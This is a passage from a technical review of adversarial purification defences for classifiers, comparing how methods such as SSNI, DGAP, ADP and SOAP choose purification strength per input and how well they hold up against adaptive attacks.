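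The measured strength an image requires can therefore reflect more than one effect. With fresh noise, an image may be classified correctly at t = 100 because the denoising shrank the attack enough, or because the attacker aimed at a different anchor point. Only the shrinkage is a property of the image and the attack, and using known noise isolates it. In that setting, Liu and Wei measured the compression rate, which is the size of a small change after purification divided by its size before. Across three samplers with different numbers of steps, they found that accuracy depended only on this rate.

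### Distance to the decision boundary

Liu and Wei explain that curve by the classifier's margins. For each test image, they searched for the margin, the smallest attack budget that changes the label. If purification multiplies an attack of size ε by a compression rate r, the attack should fail when rε is below the margin. The share of images with a margin above rε then predicts robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. With margins measured at the anchor points, the prediction for 100 steps was 26.0% for DDPM, and the measured figure was 23.7%. For DDIM, a deterministic sampler, the prediction was 10.6% and the measured figure was 10.9%. The fit was poorer for a version that skips the forward noise, with 40.9% predicted and 34.9% measured.

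The rule also implies that the strength each image needs is the first t at which r falls below its margin divided by ε. Liu and Wei measured the table's compression rates and accuracies for DDPM. The last column is the compression rate times the budget of 8 levels.

| Steps of noise | Compression rate | Accuracy, known noise | Margin an image needs (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 4.4 |
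| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 1.8 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 1.6 |

The first 50 steps remove about 70% of the change, and the next 100 remove only another 10%. An image with a margin of 2.4 levels would need 50 steps, and one with a margin of 1.6 levels would need 150. If the rule holds for single images, a difference in margin of less than one level out of 255 can triple the required strength. The compression rate also varies. At 100 steps it averages 0.231 with a standard deviation of 0.046, so an image's margin would not determine its required strength exactly.

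*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that margins vary widely between images in a single data set and pointed out that attacks with a fixed budget hide this variation. For one image, the nearest point where the label changes was 0.178 away, but a standard attack produced an adversarial example 0.494 away, having crossed the boundary much earlier. Such an attack moves the image well into the wrong class, so the defence must also undo the extra distance.

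Attackers can also push an image further into the wrong class on purpose. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) detects attacks partly by adding Gaussian noise and checking whether the prediction changes. Ordinary adversarial examples lay very close to the decision boundary, but those the attacker optimised to pass the noise test lay further inside the wrong class. The minimum purification that works therefore depends on the attacker's aim as well as on where the original photograph lay.

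At the upper end, the best evidence on margins concerns noise without any denoising. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a classifier with a flat boundary. If it mislabels a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the distance to the boundary is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23, although a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away. They then found, for each test image, the noise level that produced 1% errors and the nearest error that PGD could reach. For several neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of the plotted points, each of which pooled 50 images, lay close to the flat-boundary prediction. Images further from the boundary tolerated more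 noise. This applies directly to randomised smoothing, but only by analogy to diffusion purification, where the classifier labels a denoised picture.

A direct test would measure each image's margin, attack all the images with changes of equal ℓ2 size, use repeated draws to find the purification strength each one needs, and plot that strength against the margin. No such test seems to have been published. Fan found that the classifier's confidence did not explain the differences between classes, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because an image can receive high confidence and still lie close to a boundary.

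Even if margins explain most of the variation in required strength, they would not by themselves justify a per-input defence. An image with a larger margin should need less compression. It should also keep its label under stronger compression, because purification can alter the picture more before the label changes. The range of strengths that works for one image would then lie inside the range for any image with a larger margin. A single setting within the narrowest non-empty range would therefore suit every image for which any strength works.

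The ranges of purification that work for different inputs fail to overlap only if some inputs need and tolerate heavy cleaning while others tolerate only light cleaning. Differences in attack size can cause this, because a larger attack raises the minimum cleaning an image needs without changing its content. The extreme case is a mix of attacked and unaltered images, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* uses the score norm as a signal of that difference. But Tang and colleagues gave all their attacked photographs the same attack budget and still found a gap of 11 to 15 points between fixed and oracle accuracy. Unless much of that gap comes from labels that were correct for only one or two passes, it suggests that the images differ in content or in the direction of the attack.

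### The direction of the attack, and noise that varies within an image

A diffusion model can shrink two changes of equal size by different amounts because it compresses some directions more than others. Liu and Wei show this for data that follow a Gaussian distribution, where one small denoising step of size h multiplies a change in a direction with variance σ² by 1 − h/σ². With h = 0.001, 30 steps leave 97% of a change in a direction with variance 1, along which images naturally vary, but 4% of a change in a direction with variance 0.01. They found the same pattern in a real diffusion model, where random changes shrank a lot at first but little once what remained lay along natural directions. An attack that resembles natural variation should therefore need more purification than one that resembles static, though Liu and Wei did not compare how much purification two such attacks need.

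Huang and colleagues split images into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry edges and fine grain. Attacked images matched clean ones at low and middle frequencies but diverged at high frequencies, and common attacks differed in which frequencies they changed most and by how much. They infer that uniform noise is too strong for the low frequencies and too weak for the high ones. But uniform Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, so the divergence D_t depends only on the total size of δ, not on its frequency. The idea that an attack's frequency affects how much purification it needs is therefore conjecture, and any such effect must come through the denoising step or the classifier.

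Noise that varies within an image changes the calculation. If pixel value j receives noise scaled by W_j, the divergence becomes

$$D_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\sum_j \frac{\delta_j^2}{W_j^2}$$

Concentrating noise where the attacker made the largest changes hides the attack better than spreading the same amount evenly. If the attacker changed all values equally, uneven noise works less well than even noise. The benefit of uneven noise therefore depends on how well the defender guesses where the largest changes are.

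*MANI-Pure* guesses from the spectrum of the input:

1. Divide the frequencies into eight bands and compute the average magnitude in each.
2. Give each band a weight that is larger when the magnitude is smaller, because weak bands are usually the high frequencies, where attacks concentrate.
3. Transform the weights back into a map over the pixels, and multiply the Gaussian noise by this map.

The last step weakens the link to frequency, because the map varies the noise by location in the picture and not by frequency band. Independent noise that is stronger at some pixels than others still has, on average, equal power at all frequencies.

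Adding the map to DiffPure raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 85.35% to 86.91% on 512 CIFAR-10 images, a difference of eight images. Most of the full system's improvement came from a second component, which keeps the low-frequency magnitudes of the input during denoising. The attacks were also weak, so the results provide little evidence of how the map performs against a strong one. PGD with 10 steps and 10 EOT samples lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only one point, from 86.52% to 85.55%, whereas Lee and Kim had lowered it to 46.84% on a different classifier.

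In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) add more noise to the regions the classifier attends to most. They combine the activations in each block of the network into a map of how much each region influences its decision. Pixels above a threshold on this map receive noise up to a high level t_l, and the rest up to a lower level t_s. From t_l down to t_s, the diffusion model fills in the heavily noised regions from their surroundings. Below t_s, it denoises the whole picture as usual. Both levels are the same for every input, but the average noise strength varies with the size of the heavily noised area.

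They argue that changes in these regions do most of the harm, while light noise elsewhere preserves the content. This would widen the working range at both ends, provided that the important regions are not also where losing detail damages the picture most. An object's identifying detail often lies where a classifier attends, and heavy noise there could lower the upper end. The map also comes from the classifier's response to the attacked image, so an attacker who can change the label may be able to move the mask as well.

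## Choosing the strength from a measurement of the input

A selector has neither the true label nor the original image, so it must set the strength from something it can measure on the input. Published defences have used the variety of the pixel values, a diffusion model's estimate of how far the input lies from clean data, and the shift in the classifier's output after a light trial purification. A defence can respond only to the differences between inputs that its measurement captures. Pixel variety mostly reflects the content of a picture, while the other two mostly reflect the attack.

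### Image entropy

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) combines smoothing with quantisation, which divides the range of pixel values, 0–255, into intervals and replaces every value in an interval with a single value. Using fewer intervals cleans the image more heavily. The researchers wanted one filter for both ImageNet photographs and MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, but attacks on digits need much larger pixel changes. In one of their examples, the change had to be at least 50 times stronger to fool a classifier on a digit than on a colour photograph.

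Their selector is the image's entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. If p_i is the share of pixels with value i, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits for a uniformly grey image and 8 bits for one that uses all 256 values equally often. An image of a digit with 80% black pixels and the rest spread evenly over 64 greys has an entropy of about 1.9 bits. For a colour image, the defence averages the entropies of the three colour channels.

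1. If the entropy is below 4.0, quantise the image to two intervals.
2. If it is between 4.0 and 5.0, quantise to four intervals.
3. If it is above 5.0, quantise to six intervals and smooth the result with a cross-shaped filter, which averages a pixel with the three nearest in each of four directions. For each pixel, keep the quantised or the smoothed value, whichever is closer to the original.
4. Classify both the original and the cleaned image. If the labels differ, report an attack.

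Simple images get heavier quantisation because the attacker has probably changed them more and because a digit is still legible in two shades. The last step makes the method a detector, though the cleaned image's label could also be used as the final classification. Against attackers who did not know about the filter, the method caught 95.00% of 21,673 adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 2.13% of the same number of clean images. Cleaning restored the original label for 94.16% of the adversarial examples caught.

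It is less clear how much of this came from choosing the strength per image. Before adding the selector, Liang and colleagues tested different numbers of intervals, using the same number for every image in each test. They scored each setting by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Intervals for every image | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on MNIST | 96.43% | 96.35% | 13.51% |
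| F1 on ImageNet | 71.46% | 86.41% | 88.11% |

They concluded that no single setting suits both collections. But four intervals score within 0.1 points of the best setting on digits and within 1.7 points on photographs, so a fixed defence would have given most of the benefit of choosing the quantisation. The collapse at six intervals is probably due to their width. The attacks on digits shifted pixels by 0.2 of the full range, or 51 levels. With four intervals, each is 64 levels wide, so a black pixel raised to 51 stays in the lowest one and quantisation gives it the same value as the other black pixels. With six, each is only about 43 levels wide, so the pixel falls in the second interval and the change remains.

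The thresholds may therefore do little more than separate digits from photographs. They also leave the strength almost unchanged when the attack grows. On photographs, doubling the budget of a single-step attack from 1 to 2 levels lowered the share of attacks caught from 89.56% to 78.90%. An attacker who knew the filter and searched for changes that would keep the label the same before and after cleaning succeeded on 67.37% of 1,000 digits.

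### The score norm

SSNI, the method from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, estimates how far an image lies from clean data using the score, which is the gradient of the image's log-probability. The score points in the direction of small pixel changes that would make the image more probable, and its length, the score norm, measures how steeply the log-probability rises in that direction. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score at x is −x, so the norm is 0.5 at an ordinary point half a standard deviation from the centre and 4 at an outlier four standard deviations away.

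Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, but a denoising network can estimate its score. At noise level t, the score is

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = -\frac{x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x]}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

where E[x₀ | x] is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is. The norm is the distance between the image and this estimate (scaled to the contrast at level t), divided by the variance of the noise. An image that a denoiser would change a lot therefore has a large score norm.

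The score depends on the noise level at which the network evaluates the image, and nobody knows the right level for an image in advance. SSNI therefore averages the score over noise levels between 0 and 20 steps, a technique from earlier work on detecting attacks, and takes the norm of the average. With a score from a single level, SSNI lowered robust accuracy for all three purifiers in tests on CIFAR-10. When the researchers attacked one batch of CIFAR-10 images with budgets from 0 to 8/255, the norm rose steadily with the budget.

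To turn the norm into a noise level, SSNI needs to know which norms are normal. The researchers measured 5,000 clean images from the training data and tried two formulas. Writing n(x) for the norm of the averaged score,

$$t_{\text{linear}}(x)=\frac{n(x)-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}\,t^*+b,\qquad t_{\text{sigmoid}}(x)=\frac{t^*+b}{1+e^{-(n(x)-\mu)/\tau}}$$

In both formulas, t* is the noise level of the fixed defence and b is a bias the researchers chose. In the linear formula, n_min and n_max are the smallest and largest norms among the clean reference images and the input. In the sigmoid formula, μ is the average norm of the reference images, and τ determines how gradually the noise level rises around that average.

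Suppose the reference norms range from 20 to 120 and average 60, with t* = 100 and τ = 20. These norms are invented, but τ = 20 is the published setting. A clean image with a norm of 40 and an attacked image with a norm of 100 would receive the following numbers of noise steps.

| Input | Linear, b = 0 | Linear, b = 20 | Sigmoid, b = 0 | Sigmoid, b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, norm 40 | 20 | 40 | 27 | 32 |
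| Attacked, norm 100 | 80 | 100 | 88 | 106 |

Without a bias, no image gets more than t* steps, so an attacked image usually gets less purification than under the fixed defence. Adding a bias b removes this limit. The linear formula adds the same number of steps to every image, whereas in the sigmoid formula most of the added steps go to images with large norms. Raising b lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. With the linear formula on CIFAR-10, increasing b from 0 to 30 lowered clean accuracy from 92.91% to 91.45% and raised robust accuracy from 46.29% to 47.23%.

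### What SSNI gained

The main test added the sigmoid version to three purifiers: DiffPure; GDMP, which repeats whole rounds of purification; and Lee and Kim's method, whose rounds use increasing amounts of noise. The attacker knew the whole defence and used PGD with 20 EOT runs per step. The attack took 200 steps with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 20 steps with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Each figure is the average of three runs on the same 512 images, and the ± values are standard deviations over the runs.

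| Data and purifier | Clean, fixed | Clean, SSNI | Robust, fixed | Robust, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71% | 93.29% | 47.98% ± 0.64 | 48.63% ± 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45% | 94.08% | 36.72% ± 1.05 | 40.95% ± 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim | 90.10% | 93.55% | 56.05% ± 1.11 | 56.45% ± 0.28 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23% | 70.25% | 30.34% ± 0.72 | 33.66% ± 1.04 |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22% | 75.07% | 0.39% ± 0.03 | 5.21% ± 0.24 |
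| ImageNet, Lee and Kim | 70.18% | 72.69% | 42.45% ± 0.92 | 43.48% ± 0.25 |

With DiffPure on CIFAR-10, SSNI corrected about 18 more of the 512 clean images but only about three more of the attacked ones. That robust gain of 0.65 points and the 0.40-point gain with Lee and Kim's method are both about the size of the variation between runs. The standard deviations also exclude variation from the random choice of the 512 images. With a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, the robust gains were 0.32, 2.48 and 0.06 points, with the purifiers in the same order. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy rose in four comparisons and fell slightly in two, and under a BPDA attack it changed by at most about a point.

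The gains with GDMP and on ImageNet are too large to be variation between runs, but they could come from stronger purification of attacked images in general. GDMP's fixed setting on ImageNet is a single round of 45 steps, compared with 150 for DiffPure, and it gives almost no protection. If SSNI's bias raised the noise for most attacked images, robust accuracy would rise even if the differences in noise among those images were arbitrary. The paper doesn't report the average number of steps SSNI used for clean or for attacked images.

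The gain in clean accuracy is unsurprising, because under the sigmoid formula a clean image with an average norm gets only half of t* + b steps. A fixed defence could get part of this gain by using less noise on every image. In the researchers' ℓ2 tests, DiffPure ran with t* = 75 instead of 100, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.09 points higher, at 91.80%, compared with SSNI's gain of 3.58 points. More interestingly, SSNI's robust accuracy did not fall when clean images got less noise. To show that a fixed setting could not do as well, the researchers would have had to run DiffPure at several lower noise levels under the same ℓ∞ attack, and they don't report this. They also chose τ = 20 because robust accuracy peaked there, but kept the published t* for DiffPure, so the small robust gains on CIFAR-10 may come partly from tuning.

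SSNI's linear formula also raised clean accuracy, but it lowered robust accuracy in all six ℓ∞ comparisons on CIFAR-10, by 0.1 to 4.1 points. The paper proves that a fixed defence is a special case of SSNI and that choosing the noise level per input allows a wider range of purified images. The theorem doesn't establish that the selector picks the better images from that range, and with the linear formula the selector often picked worse ones.

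The general pattern did not hold when the classifier was a Swin Transformer, a different type of network. SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy by only 0.19 points, but its robust accuracy by 2.54 points, from 37.11% to 39.65%. How the gain is split between clean and attacked images therefore depends partly on the classifier.

These tests reveal little about whether SSNI tailors the noise to individual attacked images. Every attacked image in a comparison had the same budget, and the evidence for the score norm as a signal is that it rises with the budget. SSNI could have achieved all the gains in the table by recognising attacked images as a group and giving them all a similar amount of noise. A simple check would be to shuffle SSNI's noise levels among the attacked images and measure accuracy again. If accuracy did not change, the selector would be acting only as a detector of attacks.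 The paper doesn't report this check, or a test with mixed budgets, in which the norm would vary more between attacked images.

### Later work on SSNI

The most direct outside test comes from speech. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* adds a version of SSNI to AudioPure, an audio counterpart of DiffPure, to protect a system that decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker. It measures performance by the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the decision threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, so lower values are better.

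The per-input version did slightly worse throughout and ran about 22 times slower. On speech without an attack, its EER was 2.95%, against 2.90% for AudioPure with a single noise step for every recording. Under three white-box attacks, its average EERs were 3.85%, 3.63% and 3.68%, against 3.58%, 3.48% and 3.42% for AudioPure. This may be because stronger purification hurt performance on both kinds of speech. In separate measurements in the same paper, raising AudioPure's strength from one step to two increased the EER from 2.90% to 4.35% on speech without an attack and from 3.85% to 4.70% on attacked speech. If the lightest setting is best for both, choosing a strength for each input can do little except add mistakes. SSNI might do better on a system where attacked speech needs more noise. The implementation also derives its noise levels from the diffusion model's noise predictions, so it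 may not match the original exactly.

The researchers' own method, PnP, adapts the noise to the recording but keeps its strength fixed. A network predicts a direction for the noise from the recording, and PnP mixes this prediction with ordinary Gaussian noise. They train the network on pairs of clean and attacked recordings so that the speaker-verification system gives both the same identity after the noise is added. On speech without an attack, the one-step version raised the EER from 1.25% to 1.75%, a smaller increase than AudioPure caused. Because PnP doesn't vary the strength, the improvement is not evidence for choosing the strength per input.

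Other researchers have cited SSNI mainly as one of several alternatives to uniform noise. Huang and colleagues group it with methods that vary the noise within an image. They also mention DiffCap (2025), which applies such ideas to models that handle both images and text.

### A light trial purification

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) bases the strength of purification on the classifier's own output. Its defence, DGAP, protects detectors that label a recording as genuine speech or as a deepfake, which is speech that a machine has synthesised or converted to another voice. The attacker slightly changes a deepfake that the detector would recognise so that it passes as genuine. Strong purification can erase the faint traces of synthesis that the detector relies on, along with the attack. The detector may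 then label even an unaltered deepfake as genuine.

DGAP converts the recording to a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time, and purifies this image with a diffusion model. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned the model on both genuine and synthetic speech, so that it would not treat all signs of synthesis as noise. Let s(v) be the detector's score for "genuine" on recording v. The selector uses the score gap, which is the fall in this score after a light purification at noise level t_g:

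$$d(v)=s(v)-s(\hat v_{t_g}),\qquad \eta=\mu_c+\gamma\,\sigma_c$$

The threshold η comes from the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the gap on unattacked recordings, and γ controls how cautious the defence is. The procedure has three steps.

1. Purify the recording lightly and calculate the score gap.
2. If the gap is at or below the threshold, classify the original recording without any purification.
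3. If the gap is above the threshold, purify the original recording at a much stronger level t_p and classify the result.

Suppose unattacked recordings have an average gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and γ = 2. The threshold is then 0.9. A genuine recording whose score falls from 3.0 to 2.8 has a gap of 0.2 and passes unchanged. An attacked deepfake whose score falls from 2.5 to −1.0 has a gap of 3.5, so DGAP purifies it strongly. The idea is that light noise disrupts the attacker's fragile adjustments but barely affects ordinary speech.

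Kayhan and Yan tested DGAP on three detectors with 600 deepfakes and 600 genuine recordings. They chose the two noise levels and γ using other recordings, and used one setting per detector for all attacks. The attacks were PGD under two norms and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the detector. In the main test, the attacker knew the detector but not the defence. They scored each defence by a combined error, the EER without an attack plus the average EER under the three attacks, so a combined error of 10% could mean 5% on each.

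| Detector | No defence | DiffPure | DGAP | Recordings without an attack flagged | Attacked recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 53.78% | 12.56% | 5.61% | 5.1% | 93.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 23.99% | 11.26% | 5.18% | 2.1% | 94.4% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 50.85% | 29.69% | 21.65% | 23.9% | 90.0% |

On every detector, DGAP had a lower combined error than nine other defences, all of which use fixed strengths. On AASIST, DGAP's EER without an attack was 1.83%, compared with 4.11% for DiffPure and 1.17% with no defence. The average under attack fell from 8.45% to 3.78%. But the two parts of the combined error overlap. The EER under attack compares attacked deepfakes with unattacked genuine recordings, so leaving genuine speech alone lowers both parts.

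SSNI's results leave open whether a fixed defence could do as well with a stronger setting. Kayhan and Yan addressed this question for DGAP by comparing it with purifying every recording at either the best fixed level or DGAP's stronger level. They made the comparison on the recordings they had used to choose the settings. The table averages their EERs over the three attacks.

| Detector | Best fixed level | DGAP's level for every recording | DGAP |
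|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 15.8% (160 steps) | 19.7% (280 steps) | 8.3% |
| RawGAT-ST | 19.4% (160 steps) | 23.8% (300 steps) | 9.7% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 24.8% (120 steps) | 26.1% (160 steps) | 21.3% |

Applying the stronger level to every recording gave worse results than the best fixed level under every attack on every detector, but applying it only to flagged recordings gave better results. The improvement therefore comes from the selection, not from stronger purification in general. It was smallest on Res-TSSDNet, where the strong level was close to the best fixed one and the selector flagged nearly a quarter of unattacked recordings.

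This is stronger evidence than SSNI's for a per-input defence, but it only supports separating attacked recordings from the rest. DGAP has two strengths, zero and t_p, and treats every flagged recording the same way. When Kayhan and Yan tuned the settings separately for each attack, the best setting for one was usually not the best for another. Attacked recordings may therefore need different strengths, which DGAP doesn't try to provide.

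### When the attacker knows about the trial

In a further test, the attacker knew about the trial, the threshold and the strong purification. Kayhan and Yan used 20 PGD steps with BPDA and eight EOT runs per step. They tested 120 deepfakes and 120 genuine recordings on two detectors.

| Defence | AASIST, combined error | RawGAT-ST, combined error |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.17% | 24.17% |
| Quantisation | 20.00% | 20.83% |
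| Band-pass filter | 25.00% | 15.83% |
| DiffPure | 29.17% | 18.33% |
| DGAP | 25.00% | 14.17% |

On AASIST, simple quantisation of the sound wave beat DGAP by five points. DGAP did better than DiffPure on both detectors, mostly because it left unattacked recordings alone. On AASIST, the EER under attack was 25.00% with DGAP and 26.67% with DiffPure, a difference of about two recordings in 120. On RawGAT-ST, it was 13.33% with DGAP and 14.17% with DiffPure, a difference of about one recording.

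This happened because DGAP now flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, down from more than 90%. The attack had pushed most of the score gaps to just below the threshold, so those recordings never received strong purification. This also weakened the attack, because the attacker has fewer ways to fool the detector when the change must also stay stable under light purification. On AASIST, the EER under attack remained well below the undefended 64.17%, though on RawGAT-ST it fell only from 23.33% to 13.33%.

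Both purifiers are probably less robust than these figures suggest. Kayhan and Yan note that more PGD steps or more averaging could lower the measured robustness further. The approximation in BPDA can also make a purifier look more robust than it is. In the SSNI experiments on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.90% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.98% under an attack that computed gradients through the purifier. With those caveats, the results for DGAP resemble SSNI's results with DiffPure on CIFAR-10. In both cases, when the attacker knows the defence, most of the measured benefit comes from handling unattacked inputs better.

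### Choosing a signal, and how each one misfires

The right signal depends on which inputs need different strengths. If strong cleaning spoils clean inputs but most attacked inputs need it, the selector only has to tell the two groups apart, and the score norm or the score gap may be enough. If the defender expects very different kinds of picture, such as scanned digits and photographs, a measure of content is more relevant. Tang and colleagues measured a gap among photographs attacked with the same budget, and closing it requires a signal that ranks those photographs by the strength they need. There is no published evidence that any of the three signals can do this.

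Entropy takes very little computation, but it depends only on how often each pixel value occurs, not on how the values are arranged. A smooth gradient from black to white and a screen of random static can both reach 8 bits, although only the static resembles noise. An attack can also change the entropy of a simple picture. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, but an attacker who spreads its pixels evenly over the 17 values that a budget of 8 levels allows raises the entropy to 4.09 bits. That is just over the first threshold, so the attack would cause the image to get lighter quantisation.

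The score norm can be large for any picture that is unusual under the diffusion model, including clean pictures from a poor camera or of a rare subject. Such a picture would get extra noise even if its identifying detail is too fine to survive it. Giving an attacked picture too little noise may be a more serious error. In the Gaussian example by Liu and Wei, denoising removed changes most slowly along the directions in which the data vary most. For Gaussian data, a change of size δ along a direction with variance σ² changes the score by δ/σ² in magnitude, so a change along a direction with variance 1 has one hundredth the effect of an equal change along one with variance 0.01. An attack that resembles natural variation would then get the least purification, even though it is the kind that purification removes most slowly. Whether real attacks on photographs behave this way is an open question,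 but a defender should not assume that a picture with a small score norm needs little purification.

A trial purification is the only one of these signals that takes the classifier into account, but it requires an extra run of the purifier on every input. It also gives false alarms on clean inputs close to a decision boundary. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the classifier labelled a photograph of mixed fruit "pineapple" with only 19.55% confidence. Their filter changed the label to "lemon", so the defence reported an attack on an unaltered picture. How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the system treats flagged inputs. DGAP purifies them, and the detector may still classify them correctly, whereas a system that rejects them loses them all. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, DGAP's detection and false-alarm rates on AASIST would mean about 55 false alarms for each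 attack it caught, which is tolerable only because flagged recordings are purified instead of rejected.

The trial can also miss an attack if the attacker's change is large or pushes the input far into the wrong class. Light purification may then leave the output almost the same, and the input that most needs strong cleaning gets none. This may be why Liang and colleagues caught fewer attacks at the larger budget. DGAP also flags only recordings that look less genuine after the trial. An attacker who wanted genuine speech to be rejected as fake would produce a gap in the other direction, which DGAP ignores. Kayhan and Yan consider only attackers who disguise deepfakes, but a defence for a classifier with many classes would have to look for shifts in any direction.

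Before building a selector, a defender can test whether a signal tracks the strength that attacked inputs need. The defender finds each input's required strength through repeated purification, then compares the ranking of inputs by required strength with their ranking by the signal. The comparison should exclude clean inputs, because they would make any detector of attacks look like a good guide to strength. The published evidence for SSNI and DGAP doesn't include this test. It links SSNI's score norm to the attack budget and DGAP's score gap to the presence of an attack.

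## Purifying in repeated steps and deciding when to stop

A selector that measures the input has to predict how much purification an image needs. An iterative defence instead produces a series of increasingly purified images, so it can check the result after each step and stop at any point. It can also recalculate the direction after each small correction, whereas a single-step defence makes one large correction.

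Several small corrections can be safer than one large one. In the earlier example with data clustered at 1 and −1, adding noise for 200 steps sent 8% of points to the wrong cluster, while adding it for 100 steps misplaced only 0.2%. Four rounds of 100 steps, with denoising after each, would misplace less than 1%. But each round works on the output of the one before, so it can't restore detail that an earlier round removed. *NADD* points out that the theorem behind diffusion purification doesn't guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. If one round turns a dog into a convincing frog, later rounds will usually produce a cleaner image of a frog. If each round kept the right class for 98% of the images that still had it, eight rounds would keep it for about 85%.

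### Small steps along a learned score

*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* introduced ADP, which moves the image in the direction of the score, towards more probable images.

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 of the pixel range, or about 64 levels out of 255.
2. Compute the score with a neural network and move the image a short way along it.
3. Repeat step 2 until a stopping rule applies or the number of steps reaches a maximum.
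4. Do all this ten times with fresh noise, average the classifier's output probabilities, and return the most probable class.

The score gives a direction but not a distance. To set the distance, ADP takes a tiny trial step of δ = 0.00001 and measures how much the score shrinks. If it shrinks quickly, the more probable images are close by and the real step should be short. With s for the score before the trial step and s′ for the score after it, the step size is

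$$\alpha = \lambda\,\frac{\delta}{1-\dfrac{s\cdot s'}{\|s\|^2}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

The fraction estimates how much noise the image still contains, and λ is meant to make each step shorten the score by 5%. For example, if the trial step shortens the score by 0.004%, the estimated noise is 0.25 and the step size is 0.0125.

The paper gives two versions of the stopping rule, both with a threshold of 0.001. In the main text, ADP stops when the step size falls below the threshold, which corresponds to an estimated noise of 0.02, or about 5 levels. In the printed algorithm, it stops when the score norm falls below the threshold. The paper treats a norm of 25 as the border between clean and attacked images, and if each step shrinks the norm by 5%, getting from 25 to 0.001 would take about 200 steps. Lee and Kim describe ADP as taking at most eight. If the steps work as derived, eight of them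 leave the norm at 66% of its starting value, so neither version would often end a run early, and ADP would in effect use a fixed number of steps. The paper doesn't test the rule against a fixed number.

ADP's main advance was speed, since earlier purifiers of this type took more than 1,000 random steps. One that took 1,500 had 84.12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.90% robust accuracy against BPDA with EOT. ADP reached 86.14% and 70.01%, although a later attack that used gradients through the whole defence reduced its robust accuracy to 33.48%. ADP's small steps needed the initial noise to protect well against SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the defence many times. ADP kept 80.80% accuracy against SPSA with the noise but only 47.6% without it, even though it still kept 76.87% against BPDA without the noise. Averaging more runs raised robust accuracy, with little gain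 beyond about ten.

An appendix to the same paper describes a way to choose the initial noise level for each image. Images with a score norm above 25 get the full noise of 0.25, and the rest get 0.05. This raised clean accuracy from 86.14% to 95.74% and left robust accuracy against BPDA with EOT almost unchanged, at 69.85%. No fixed noise level in the paper's tests came close to this combination. Using 0.05 for every image gave 93.35% clean accuracy but only 6.08% robust accuracy. The 95.74% clean accuracy is higher than either noise level achieved on its own, so a difference in settings may have contributed.

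The reported attack also didn't target the selector. The researchers designed another attack that lowers the score norm while fooling the classifier, and they note that the norm then separates clean from attacked images less well. They tried this attack on ADP with fixed noise but report no result for ADP with the selector. If an attacked image passed as clean, the selector would give it the noise level at which ADP offers almost no protection.

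### Choosing among several purified versions

*Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) introduced SOAP. SOAP runs PGD in reverse, changing the pixels to lower the loss on a second task that needs no label. During training, the network learns classification and this second task from the same internal features, so an attack that disturbs the features should disturb both tasks.

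The researchers tried three such tasks:

- In reconstruction, the network rebuilds the image from its internal features.
- In rotation prediction, it identifies whether someone has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- In label consistency, it has to give similar outputs for the image and for a flipped and cropped copy.

On CIFAR-10, SOAP takes five gradient steps of 4 levels each, and a cap, which is the defence's strength, limits how far any pixel value may move from the input. If the cap is too small, SOAP can't undo the attack. Because the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, SOAP purifies each image with several caps and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest loss on the second task. SOAP is therefore a selector as well as an iterative purifier, but it computes all the candidates before choosing, so it doesn't strictly have a stopping rule. As the cap increased,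 the average loss stopped falling at slightly more than the attack's true budget, which suggests that the loss can help estimate the size of the attack.

Shi and colleagues compared this choice with the oracle's choice of cap for each image. The table shows their results for two networks on CIFAR-10. They attacked only the classifier, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and no gradients through the purification.

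| Network and second task | Images | No purification | Lowest loss | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
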